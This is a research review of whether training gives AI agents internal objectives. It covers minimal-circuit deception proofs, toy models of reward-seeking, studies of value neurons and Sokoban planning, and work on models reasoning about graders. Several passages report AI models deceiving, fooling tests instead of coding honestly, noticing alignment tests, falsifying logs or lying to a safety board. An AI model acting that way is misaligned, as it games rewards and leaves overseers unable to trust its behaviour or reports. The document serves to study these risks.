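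If the evaluator also scores a fifth piece of code, which is valid and has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices, the score is −10 + 2 = −8. The informed learner can then work out that a vulnerability has a weight of −10 and that D is really worth −8, even though the evaluator gave it 2. In general, Lang and Forré prove that scores determine the true values if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator believed in.

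The correction works only if the learner knows that the evaluator missed D's vulnerability. Lang and Forré show that the learner doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the exact model allows, and if the scores still determine the true values under it. Their preliminary proposal is to build such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. This would work if a linear map could translate those features into the evaluator's concepts in a way that also matched the evaluator's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

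## Whether training selects the policies these arguments describe

Arguments from limited capacity usually describe the shortest, smallest or best policy in a class, but training may find a policy that is none of these. Applying such an argument to real agents requires a reason to think that training ends up near the policy it describes.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an agent with its own aims that solves the problem because doing so serves those aims. A daemon might predict accurately while accuracy keeps it in use, then give whatever answers serve its aims once conditions change.

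Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem contains no daemon. If a daemon works out whether it should predict well, and always concludes that it should, then a circuit without this reasoning will predict just as well with fewer gates. For example, if a million-gate circuit uses 50,000 gates for this reasoning, the other 950,000 can solve the problem without them, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest.

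This is hard to turn into a proof. "Daemon" has no agreed definition, and the parts of a circuit may be so entangled that nobody can separate the useful computation from the rest. In the extreme case, where the daemon is cryptographically scrambled, a smaller circuit may still exist, but no efficient procedure could produce it from the scrambled one. This rules out the most natural kind of proof.

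The same intuition counts against internal objectives in general. Search can reduce the number of gates in a circuit only if the task varies. A robot that always fills the same box from the same starting point, for example, could store the plan instead of a planner, which would make its circuit smaller.

### A conditional proof

In 2019 Evan Hubinger used varied tasks to argue that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. He counts a policy as deceptive if it behaves deceptively in at least one state. The argument goes as follows:

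1. Take a set of tasks and a required average return *B*. Assume that the smallest circuit that achieves *B* works by learning, so that it searches for a good policy for each task and then runs it. The tasks might all have the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples".
2. Assume that for at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which picks a member of the set at random, with equal chances, and then continues as that member.
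4. A policy's expected return on the large task equals its average return over the set. The same circuits therefore achieve *B* in both cases, and the smallest of them is the same circuit.
5. Every state of the original tasks is also a state of the large task. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive in at least one state.

Christiano's intuition does not apply to the proof because a small circuit for learning need not search for small policies. If it searches for short programs instead, and some short programs that perform well are deceptive, it may find and run one of those.

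One critic doubted the assumption that the smallest circuit would learn at all, since hard-coding a good policy for each task should be faster. Hubinger replied that a list of hard-coded policies, like any lookup table, becomes too large as the number of tasks grows. The critic agreed that a pure table would not be the smallest circuit, but expected the smallest to be a collection of very good heuristics.

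Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It works for any property that a policy has because of its behaviour in at least one state, such as "drops a block on the floor". The proof doesn't need the assumption about search either. It shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task also has a smallest circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task.

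The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, and all the evidence for deception has to come from step 2. Hubinger accepted that the proof generalises, but said the details about search make its assumptions plausible for deception, and he would be less confident in them for other properties. The equivalence is useful because it shows that anyone who hopes to show that the smallest circuit is safe for every single task must also deal with circuits that learn, since a single task can be varied enough to require learning.

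Neither side of this debate shows that neural networks resemble minimal circuits. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, for example through weight sharing, in which a network uses the same weights in several places.

### Compact policies and the volume of parameter space

A common argument for this preference is that compact policies leave more parameters free. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters. Each parameter that a policy depends on must lie within a particular tenth of its range, and the rest can take any value. A policy that depends on 50 parameters then fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of parameter space, and one that depends on 60 fills 10⁻⁶⁰. A procedure that picked at random among settings that work would find the more compact policy ten billion times as often.

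Supporters conclude that training selects for compactness as well as reward. If both this and the compression argument are right, training would favour a planner with a few simple objectives over a policy that stores many separate responses.

Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, supplies a more exact version for an idealised Bayesian learner. After *n* data points, the learner gives a region of parameter space a weight of roughly

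exp(−*nL*) · *n*^(−λ),

where *L* is the lowest average loss in the region and λ is smaller when more of the parameters can vary freely. Suppose *n* is 10,000 and two regions have values of λ of 10 and 12. If their losses are equal, the first region gets 100 million times the weight of the second. It still gets more if its loss is higher by 0.001, but not if it is higher by 0.002. Compactness can thus outweigh a small difference in performance but not a large one.

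Unlike this learner, gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and may never come near the largest region. The formula also measures compactness in one network's parameters, whereas in the compression argument compactness means program length. Some critics think the broad regions that neural networks find contain mostly bundles of heuristics. One supporter of the volume argument knew of no explicit evidence that a planner with simple objectives uses fewer parameters than such a bundle, and expected planners to emerge only from training on very many tasks.

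Compactness also does not necessarily favour a single fixed objective. A planner saves space by deriving plans from goals, and an agent might save more by deriving its goals from the situation. For example, a household robot with the rule "finish whatever is half done" could have the goal of a full box in one room and a closed door in another. The robot would rank outcomes in each room, but it need not use the same standard in every room. Participants in the debate disagreed about whether the rule itself would count as a goal.

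### What gradient descent holds fixed

Gradient descent changes a network's weights but not its size or number of layers. A 24-layer network runs all its layers on every pass, even if it has learned a reflex that needs only three, so training does not reward using fewer layers. Critics of the view that training favours inner search therefore say that gradient descent does not select for small or fast circuits. They say it favours weights with a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

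A low norm is different from a short program. One weight of 10 has an L2 norm of 10, while a hundred weights of 0.5 have a norm of 5, which means many small adjustments can produce a lower norm than one large one.

A fixed number of layers also removes much of the planner's advantage of being short. A short planning program repeats the same few lines in a loop, but a single pass through a feed-forward network can't loop. If the program repeats a routine 20 times, the network needs 20 copies of it, one after another, each with its own weights. Running the search in every situation would also use up layers that could hold stored results. The critics conclude that search is not the best use of present networks, so they don't expect gradient descent to select for it.

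Defenders reply that the compact routine they expect takes in a goal and works out how to achieve it, but need not try out plans one by one. It can also use stored results and rules of thumb. This narrows the disagreement, since the critics also expect stored computations that depend on the situation. The two sides still disagree about whether one routine serves many goals. The objection about layers is also weaker for networks that carry results from one pass to the next.

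None of this refutes Hubinger's proof, which is about whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception altogether. The critics are concerned with what usually happens, and one of them thought a similar proof could probably be given for the L2 norm.

The order in which an agent learns also matters. It picks up useful habits before its world model includes the source of its reward, so these habits respond to things closer to its own actions. Suppose the robot learns to make the pile of blocks higher, and this earns 90% of the possible reward. When it later understands what a full box is, making a full box its target can add at most the remaining 10%. If an untested strategy replaces a familiar one only when the expected improvement is large, the robot may keep its old target.

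### When reward-seeking becomes common

Turner predicts that standard training won't by itself produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a toy model to examine when training might still favour reasoning about reward.

The toy model divides an agent's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. In each environment, *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt. The reward-seeking skill *a* is the average reward of those attempts, and the local skill *b* is the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

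*J* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of an adjustable number, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent on *J* changes these underlying numbers at the following rates:

- for *p*: *k*ₚ · *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)
- for *a*: *k*ₐ · *p* · *a*(1 − *a*)
- for *b*: *k*_b · (1 − *p*) · *b*(1 − *b*)

The constants *k*, called "learnabilities", set how fast each quantity can change. Reward-seeking spreads while it earns more than the alternative, and each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts ahead and the local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win without starting ahead if it improves quickly enough.

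When training uses *n* environments, progress in one can carry over to the others. If the environments are alike and a fraction *c* of the progress carries over, learnability is effectively multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*c*. The value of *c* can differ between the tendency to reason about reward and the two skills.

The post focuses on a case where reward-seeking is rare at first but earns more, and where reasoning about reward carries over well between environments while local skills hardly do. Adding environments then speeds up the spread of reward-seeking but not of its competitor. The post uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments, *n*, at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

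A simplified calculation with illustrative values gives one point on such a boundary. Let *a* stay at 0.9 while *b* starts at 0.5, and let *k*ₚ and *k*_b both be 1. Suppose also that the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely and local skill does not carry over at all. While reward-seeking is rare, *b* takes about 13.3 units of time to reach 0.9, and the gap between *a* and *b* averages 0.132 over that period. For small *p*, the update rule makes 1/*p* fall at a rate of about *n* times the gap, so 1/*p* falls by about 13.3 × 0.132 × *n*, or 1.76*n*, by the time local skill has raised *b* to 0.9.

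If one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at the start, 1/*p* begins at 1,000. With 300 environments it falls only to about 470, which leaves reward-seeking at 0.2% of attempts. Reward-seeking needs about 570 environments (1,000/1.76) to take over, or about 5,700 if it starts at one attempt in 10,000. The number of environments needed grows in proportion to the initial rarity of reward-seeking, which is why the boundary is straight on logarithmic axes.

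The result is very sensitive to the assumption that local skills stay local. Suppose 1% of the progress in local skill carries over to every other environment. With *n* environments, the speed of reward-seeking relative to local learning is then multiplied by *n*/(1 + 0.01(*n* − 1)), which never exceeds 100. Reward-seeking needed a factor of 570 to win when starting from one attempt in 1,000, so in this simplified case no number of environments would be enough. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too and has nothing to do with reward, but the toy model counts any such skill as local.

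The post also simulates environments that differ from one another. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and nearby environments share more of their progress. Starting values and learnabilities vary at random. The relation between rarity and critical diversity was similar with up to 10,000 environments and three ways of arranging the points. The author adjusted the scale of each arrangement to bring the boundaries into range, so only the slopes of the boundaries are meaningful.

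### Objections to the toy model

A reader wanted the model to include the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking works everywhere, an agent that learns it once doesn't have to learn many local skills, so reward-seeking might win however rare it was at first. If it works only by drawing on the local skills, it takes extra effort to learn for little benefit and should lose. This matters especially for bounded agents, because the toy model has no limit on size or running time. The author concedes that the two skills probably affect each other, and expects that reward-seeking would win more easily if the model let reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill.

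In a comment, the author contrasts an agent that merely takes actions that lead to high reward with one that thinks about the grading process and optimises for it, however it understands that process. Another reader objects that this contrast combines two separate differences between agents: whether they plan ahead, and whether they treat the grading process as something they can influence. A robot could plan carefully to make a box look full without ever considering the scale, while a robot without foresight might knock the scale by accident, earn a reward, and do it more and more often.

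The choice between reward-seeking and everything else may also be too narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training would favour equally, with no special reason to expect it over the others. The toy model would have to count the other motivations as local skill, even if they generalised just as well as reward-seeking.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports that the average shift in behaviour towards a grader's preferences was 33% for the language model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version trained to exploit its rewards. That training encouraged exploitation directly, so it does not test the claim about diversity. *Physics of RL* proposes testing that claim by giving language models a known advantage from reward-seeking, training them on one or several environments,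 and measuring what carries over.

The starting probability also depends on the stage of training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that already tended to reason at length about a test's real purpose when it entered alignment training, particularly when reward was involved. A later stage that starts from such a model would need much less diversity than one that starts from a model in which reward-seeking is very rare.

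### Which of several equally good solutions wins

If two policies earn the same reward, the starting policy may decide between them. A 2026 toy model by the research group Geodesic represents a policy as a softmax over actions, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. Training changes the parameter of action *i* in proportion to

π*ᵢ* · (*rᵢ* − *r̄*),

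where π*ᵢ* is the probability of the action, *rᵢ* its reward and *r̄* the average reward.

Suppose the robot can aim for ten blocks in the box or for an image that looks full. Both earn 1 in training, while failed attempts earn 0. At first it aims for ten blocks in 30% of attempts and for the image in 10%, and the other 60% fail. The average reward is 0.4, so with a step size of 1 the three parameters change by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The new probabilities are 38%, 11% and 50%. Both successful strategies have become more common, but the ratio of the first to the second has risen from 3 to about 3.4.

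This continues for as long as some attempts fail. For two actions with the highest reward *r**, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(*r** − *r̄*),

which is positive whenever the first is more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for mixtures of whole policies, along with the result that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually dies out.

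*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for GRPO, a method that trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. If the grader accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the incorrect answers disappear, and the correct answer that was most common at the start replaces the others. If the grader accepts both equally often, the probabilities of the answers don't change.

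None of these rules includes the length of a policy. A compact objective has an advantage over a longer one with the same reward only if compactness makes it more common at the start of training or easier to learn.

Chance can also affect which strategy training selects. In practice, training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts, so two strategies that start out equally common can end up with very different frequencies, depending on which one the agent happens to try first. In Geodesic's simulations, outcomes varied most with small batches and large steps.

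The starting policy matters for a while even when the rewards differ. Suppose honest attempts at coding tasks earn 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every problem, while a trick that fools the tests always earns 1. If 20% of attempts are honest, 1% use the trick and the rest fail, the average reward is 0.17, and the parameter for honest attempts grows about 15 times as fast as the one for the trick. But once the failures are gone, any remaining use of the trick raises the average above 0.8, so honest attempts earn less than average. Without sampling noise, the trick always replaces honest attempts eventually. With sampling, a batch of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including a trick that the model uses 1% of the time, so the trick starts to spread at different times in different runs.

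Geodesic applies the same rule to motives. In one simulation, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of thought succeed equally often in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the model's behaviour during training looks the same either way. But a motive that occasionally leads the model to misbehave in training would receive slightly less reward, so an honest motive might gain on it even after starting out rare.

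### Selecting among ready-made policies

Barzdukas and colleagues tested this kind of selection in language models by first training a model to produce the alternatives. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on 1,500 examples from two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

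They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Training on B instead selected Bob and produced the opposite result. Selection was less complete in a variant where the characters differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names, as the model trained on B still occasionally reasoned in English on A and answered correctly.

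A larger experiment used 20 policies, each answering questions with three of six labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy was about 60% on questions with those labels and zero on the others. In another experiment, the labels were years, and the policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 policy the most common, at 81%, and further training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

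These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among policies that a model already contains, but the researchers had put those policies there, with labels that made them easy to tell apart. None of the policies answered questions from 2027, so changing their proportions could not produce one that did. Alice and Bob also don't need an internal objective, since a rule based on the label is enough for either of them.

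## What has been found inside trained networks

Barzdukas and colleagues knew which policies their models contained because they had put them there. With most trained networks, researchers have to look inside to find out what training produced. Their findings may concern a value, a plan or a goal, which may be recoverable from behaviour, decodable from internal activity, or used to choose actions.

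### Estimates of success in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, 2026) looked for something like a value function in language models that solve mathematics problems. They counted a correct final answer as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer.

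They trained a probe with one hidden layer to read this value from the activity of a single layer of the model. For the text so far, *s*ₜ, the probe outputs an estimate *V*(*s*ₜ), and training shrinks the square of the temporal-difference error

δₜ = γ*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁),

where γ is almost 1. At the end of the answer, the actual reward takes the place of the first term. The probe thus learns estimates that agree from one token to the next and finally match the outcome.

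Xu and colleagues then ranked the neurons (here, single coordinates of the layer's activity) by the size of the probe's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. The probe predicted about as well from the top 1% of neurons, which Xu and colleagues call the value neurons, as from the whole layer.

The predictions are only moderately good. Before a model starts its answer, predictions from the neurons score 0.67 on average over four models and two sets of problems. The score is the chance that the probe rates a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Question length alone scores 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicts better than the neurons on both sets. Once the answer is complete, predictions from the neurons mostly score above 0.8.

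Xu and colleagues also report "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They had the model complete each answer several times from the end of every paragraph and used the success rate as the value at that point. A paragraph that raises the success rate from 30% to 80% therefore raises the value by 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these changes, using only those larger than 0.3. In their illustrated examples, one neuron's activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 over all layers of one model.

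Researchers tested whether the model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% in one layer to zero. The model normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The table shows its accuracy when the same number of neurons, chosen in each of four ways, is set to zero. Wanda is a method for pruning networks.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that predict the next token | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
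|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

The model clearly needs these coordinates to do mathematics, but it may need them for a reason other than the value they carry. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They have not ruled out that the probe picked coordinates with unusually large activations, or that it would pick different ones if trained on different answers.

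A further check would be to train a new probe on the damaged activity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that deleting the direction a probe reads doesn't delete the information, so a drop in performance can't show whether the model needed that information. Xu and colleagues deleted neurons instead of a direction, but the remaining 99% of neurons might still carry the value estimate. If they do, loss of the estimate can't explain the collapse in accuracy.

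The neurons transfer fairly well between datasets. A value probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.69 on GSM8K without retraining. The same neurons also tend to appear in related models. When Xu and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, about 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same in both, against 1% expected by chance. Much of this structure therefore existed before reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers.

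### Why an estimate of success is not yet an objective

A formula from reinforcement learning led Xu and colleagues to expect value information in a capable policy. If an agent maximises reward while keeping its choices somewhat random, then

log π(*a* | *s*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / τ,

where *Q* is the value of an action and τ sets the amount of randomness. With τ = 1, an agent that takes one action 80% of the time and another 20% must value the first by log 4, or about 1.39, more than the second. They offer this as motivation, not as proof. One can apply the same formula to any policy that gives every action some probability, including a lookup table, so values obtained this way are only recoverable from behaviour.

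The probes provide stronger evidence because they decode expected success from internal activity. But an agent can predict an outcome without trying to bring it about. A student may know which exam questions she is likely to get wrong and not care. The estimate would be part of an internal objective if the model used it to compare possible continuations and tended to choose those with higher expected success. Raising the value neurons' activity for one continuation should then make the model more likely to choose it. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering experiment to future work.

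In another of their experiments, the model wrote four candidate continuations at the end of each paragraph, and an outside program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The model and the program together rank outcomes and act on the ranking, so the combined system has an internal objective. But the researchers supplied the ranking step, which was missing from the model alone. The gain also suggests that the model on its own doesn't make full use of the information about success in its neurons.

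### A goal location in a language model

Researchers also know what to look for when the prompt gives a language model its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moves through a grid towards a goal square, one step at a time. It receives the whole grid as text, including the walls. The share of optimal moves falls from 97% on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) to 79% on the largest (15 by 15).

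Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal in every trial. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour would infer both the stated goal and a weak pull towards keys.

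The researchers trained probes to predict what each square contains from the model's internal activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The better probe found the goal in at least 83% of cases at every grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess of the goal's location became less accurate as grids grew, though on average it stayed within two squares of the goal.

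After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may keep less of the map once it has chosen a move.

The researchers also tested whether the model's mistakes were optimal moves on the grid decoded from it. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good in open space, so some agreement is due to chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

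Interventions gave a less clear result. The researchers copied in activity from runs where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's move only when they copied every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Copying every layer at the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a representation of the goal. Probes can decode the goal's location, but the experiments don't show that the model uses the representation the probes read.

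### Plans in Sokoban agents

The clearest evidence of use comes from much smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks, from a family called DRC, have a grid of internal activity that matches the board, and they repeat their computation several times before each move. They learned through model-free training and had no built-in planner.

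Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a trained network. They treated a plan as a set of facts about single squares, such as whether the agent will later push a box off a square, and in which direction. A linear probe with 160 parameters, reading only the network's activity at a square, predicted these facts far better than a similar probe that read the board itself. The network had therefore computed information that the probe could not compute from the board alone. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the decoded plans improved with each round of computation.

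To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long one. If this worked, the agent would solve the level by the long route, which it normally avoids. The table compares the success rates with those for random changes of the same size.

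| Layer | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network that receives the board as an image. Each of the network's 96 channels has an activity value for every square on the board. In 59 of them, activity at a square represents a future movement from that square, usually in one direction. Wiping the memory of these 59 channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels explains only part of the difference.

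The network builds a plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It does this with small sets of weights, which it applies at every square and on every round. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases its last few steps so that another path can take over. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

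This is a plan in the strongest sense, since the network stores it and acts on it. The finding also shows that training can produce a compact search routine, as the compression argument predicts, at least in a network that can repeat its computation. It is less certain that the network has an internal objective. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed the route but not the destination. Eight of the channels mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, but the board shows these positions at every step, so erasing the stored copy is a poor test of whether the network needs them. The network also outputs a value estimate, which its designers built in for training, but neither study shows that the network uses this estimate to choose moves.

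The objective may instead lie in the weights that start paths at the targets. Competition between paths ranks alternatives, but partly by features that have little to do with the outcome. For example, the weights that continue a path straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, so the network favors straight paths. A more direct test would be to make the network start its backward paths at another kind of square and see whether it then pushes boxes there.

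### Written reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied what language models write when they reason about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, which they call "metagaming". They followed a model through part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also rose in tests of engineering skill.

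Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test where the model has a motive to falsify a log, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Metagaming can accompany both good and bad behaviour. In a test where the model can lie to a safety board about its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a significant net change. In many of the alignment tests where metagaming was common, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high.

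Later training makes the model's written reasoning harder to interpret. Between the end of this stage and the released version of o3, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

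### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore change the belief and measure the effect on behaviour. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points. A model that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap.

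In checkpoints from the training of o3, again before safety training, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late reinforcement learning, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model could finish its task only by using a tool it had promised not to use. Its belief about whether graders reward honesty or finished tasks strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early checkpoint.

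Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. The large rise in the gap after training on reward exploits is a similar check.

This method comes close to the test of an internal objective that the Sokoban studies lack. It changes which result the model expects to score highest, and the model's behaviour changes to match, so the model does use its beliefs about graders. But the method retrains the whole network, so it doesn't locate those beliefs or show how the model ranks its options. A simple rule such as "write what the grader prefers" could account for the results on coding style. The method also doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is approval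 from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

There is still little evidence from internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports by Anthropic. In the report on Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In the report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the model increasingly keeps track of whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect its behaviour.

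### Varying the network or the observations under the same reward

If the arguments from limited capacity are right, the representation an agent learns should change with its size or with how hard the rewarded fact is to work out. A direct test would keep the reward fixed and vary one of these. Several of the studies already mentioned do part of this. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents that compute for more or fewer rounds per move, and in a Sokoban agent with a feed-forward design. Plans therefore don't depend on one particular amount of computation, but these experiments were about plans, not objectives.

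The two Sokoban studies also used different observation maps. Bush and colleagues' agent receives a list of what is on each square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' agent receives coloured pixels. Both agents form plans. Neither map takes much computation to invert. The network that receives pixels begins with two layers that only take weighted sums, which is about as little computation as a decoder can use. The boards and training runs also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

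In an older set of networks, a proxy goal matched the reward to varying degrees. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a 2023 paper, uses 15 networks of 3.5 million parameters each, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. All earned the same reward for reaching the cheese, but for network *n*, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right *n* by *n* squares. When *n* is 1, going to the top-right corner earns exactly as much as going to the cheese. As *n* grows, the cheese is in the corner less often, so going to the corner earns less. The paper mainly studies the network with *n* = 5, which could still do well by heading for the corner first and then looking for the cheese.

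Højmark and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This result shows that an agent can learn a proxy that predicts the reward perfectly, but it doesn't show that limited capacity was the cause, because seeking the coin would have earned a larger network no more reward than running to the right. An experimenter could test whether limited capacity or the ambiguous reward was responsible by making the proxy slightly unreliable, so that seeking the coin earned more, and then training networks of several sizes. If only the small networks kept running to the right, limited capacity would be a much better explanation.
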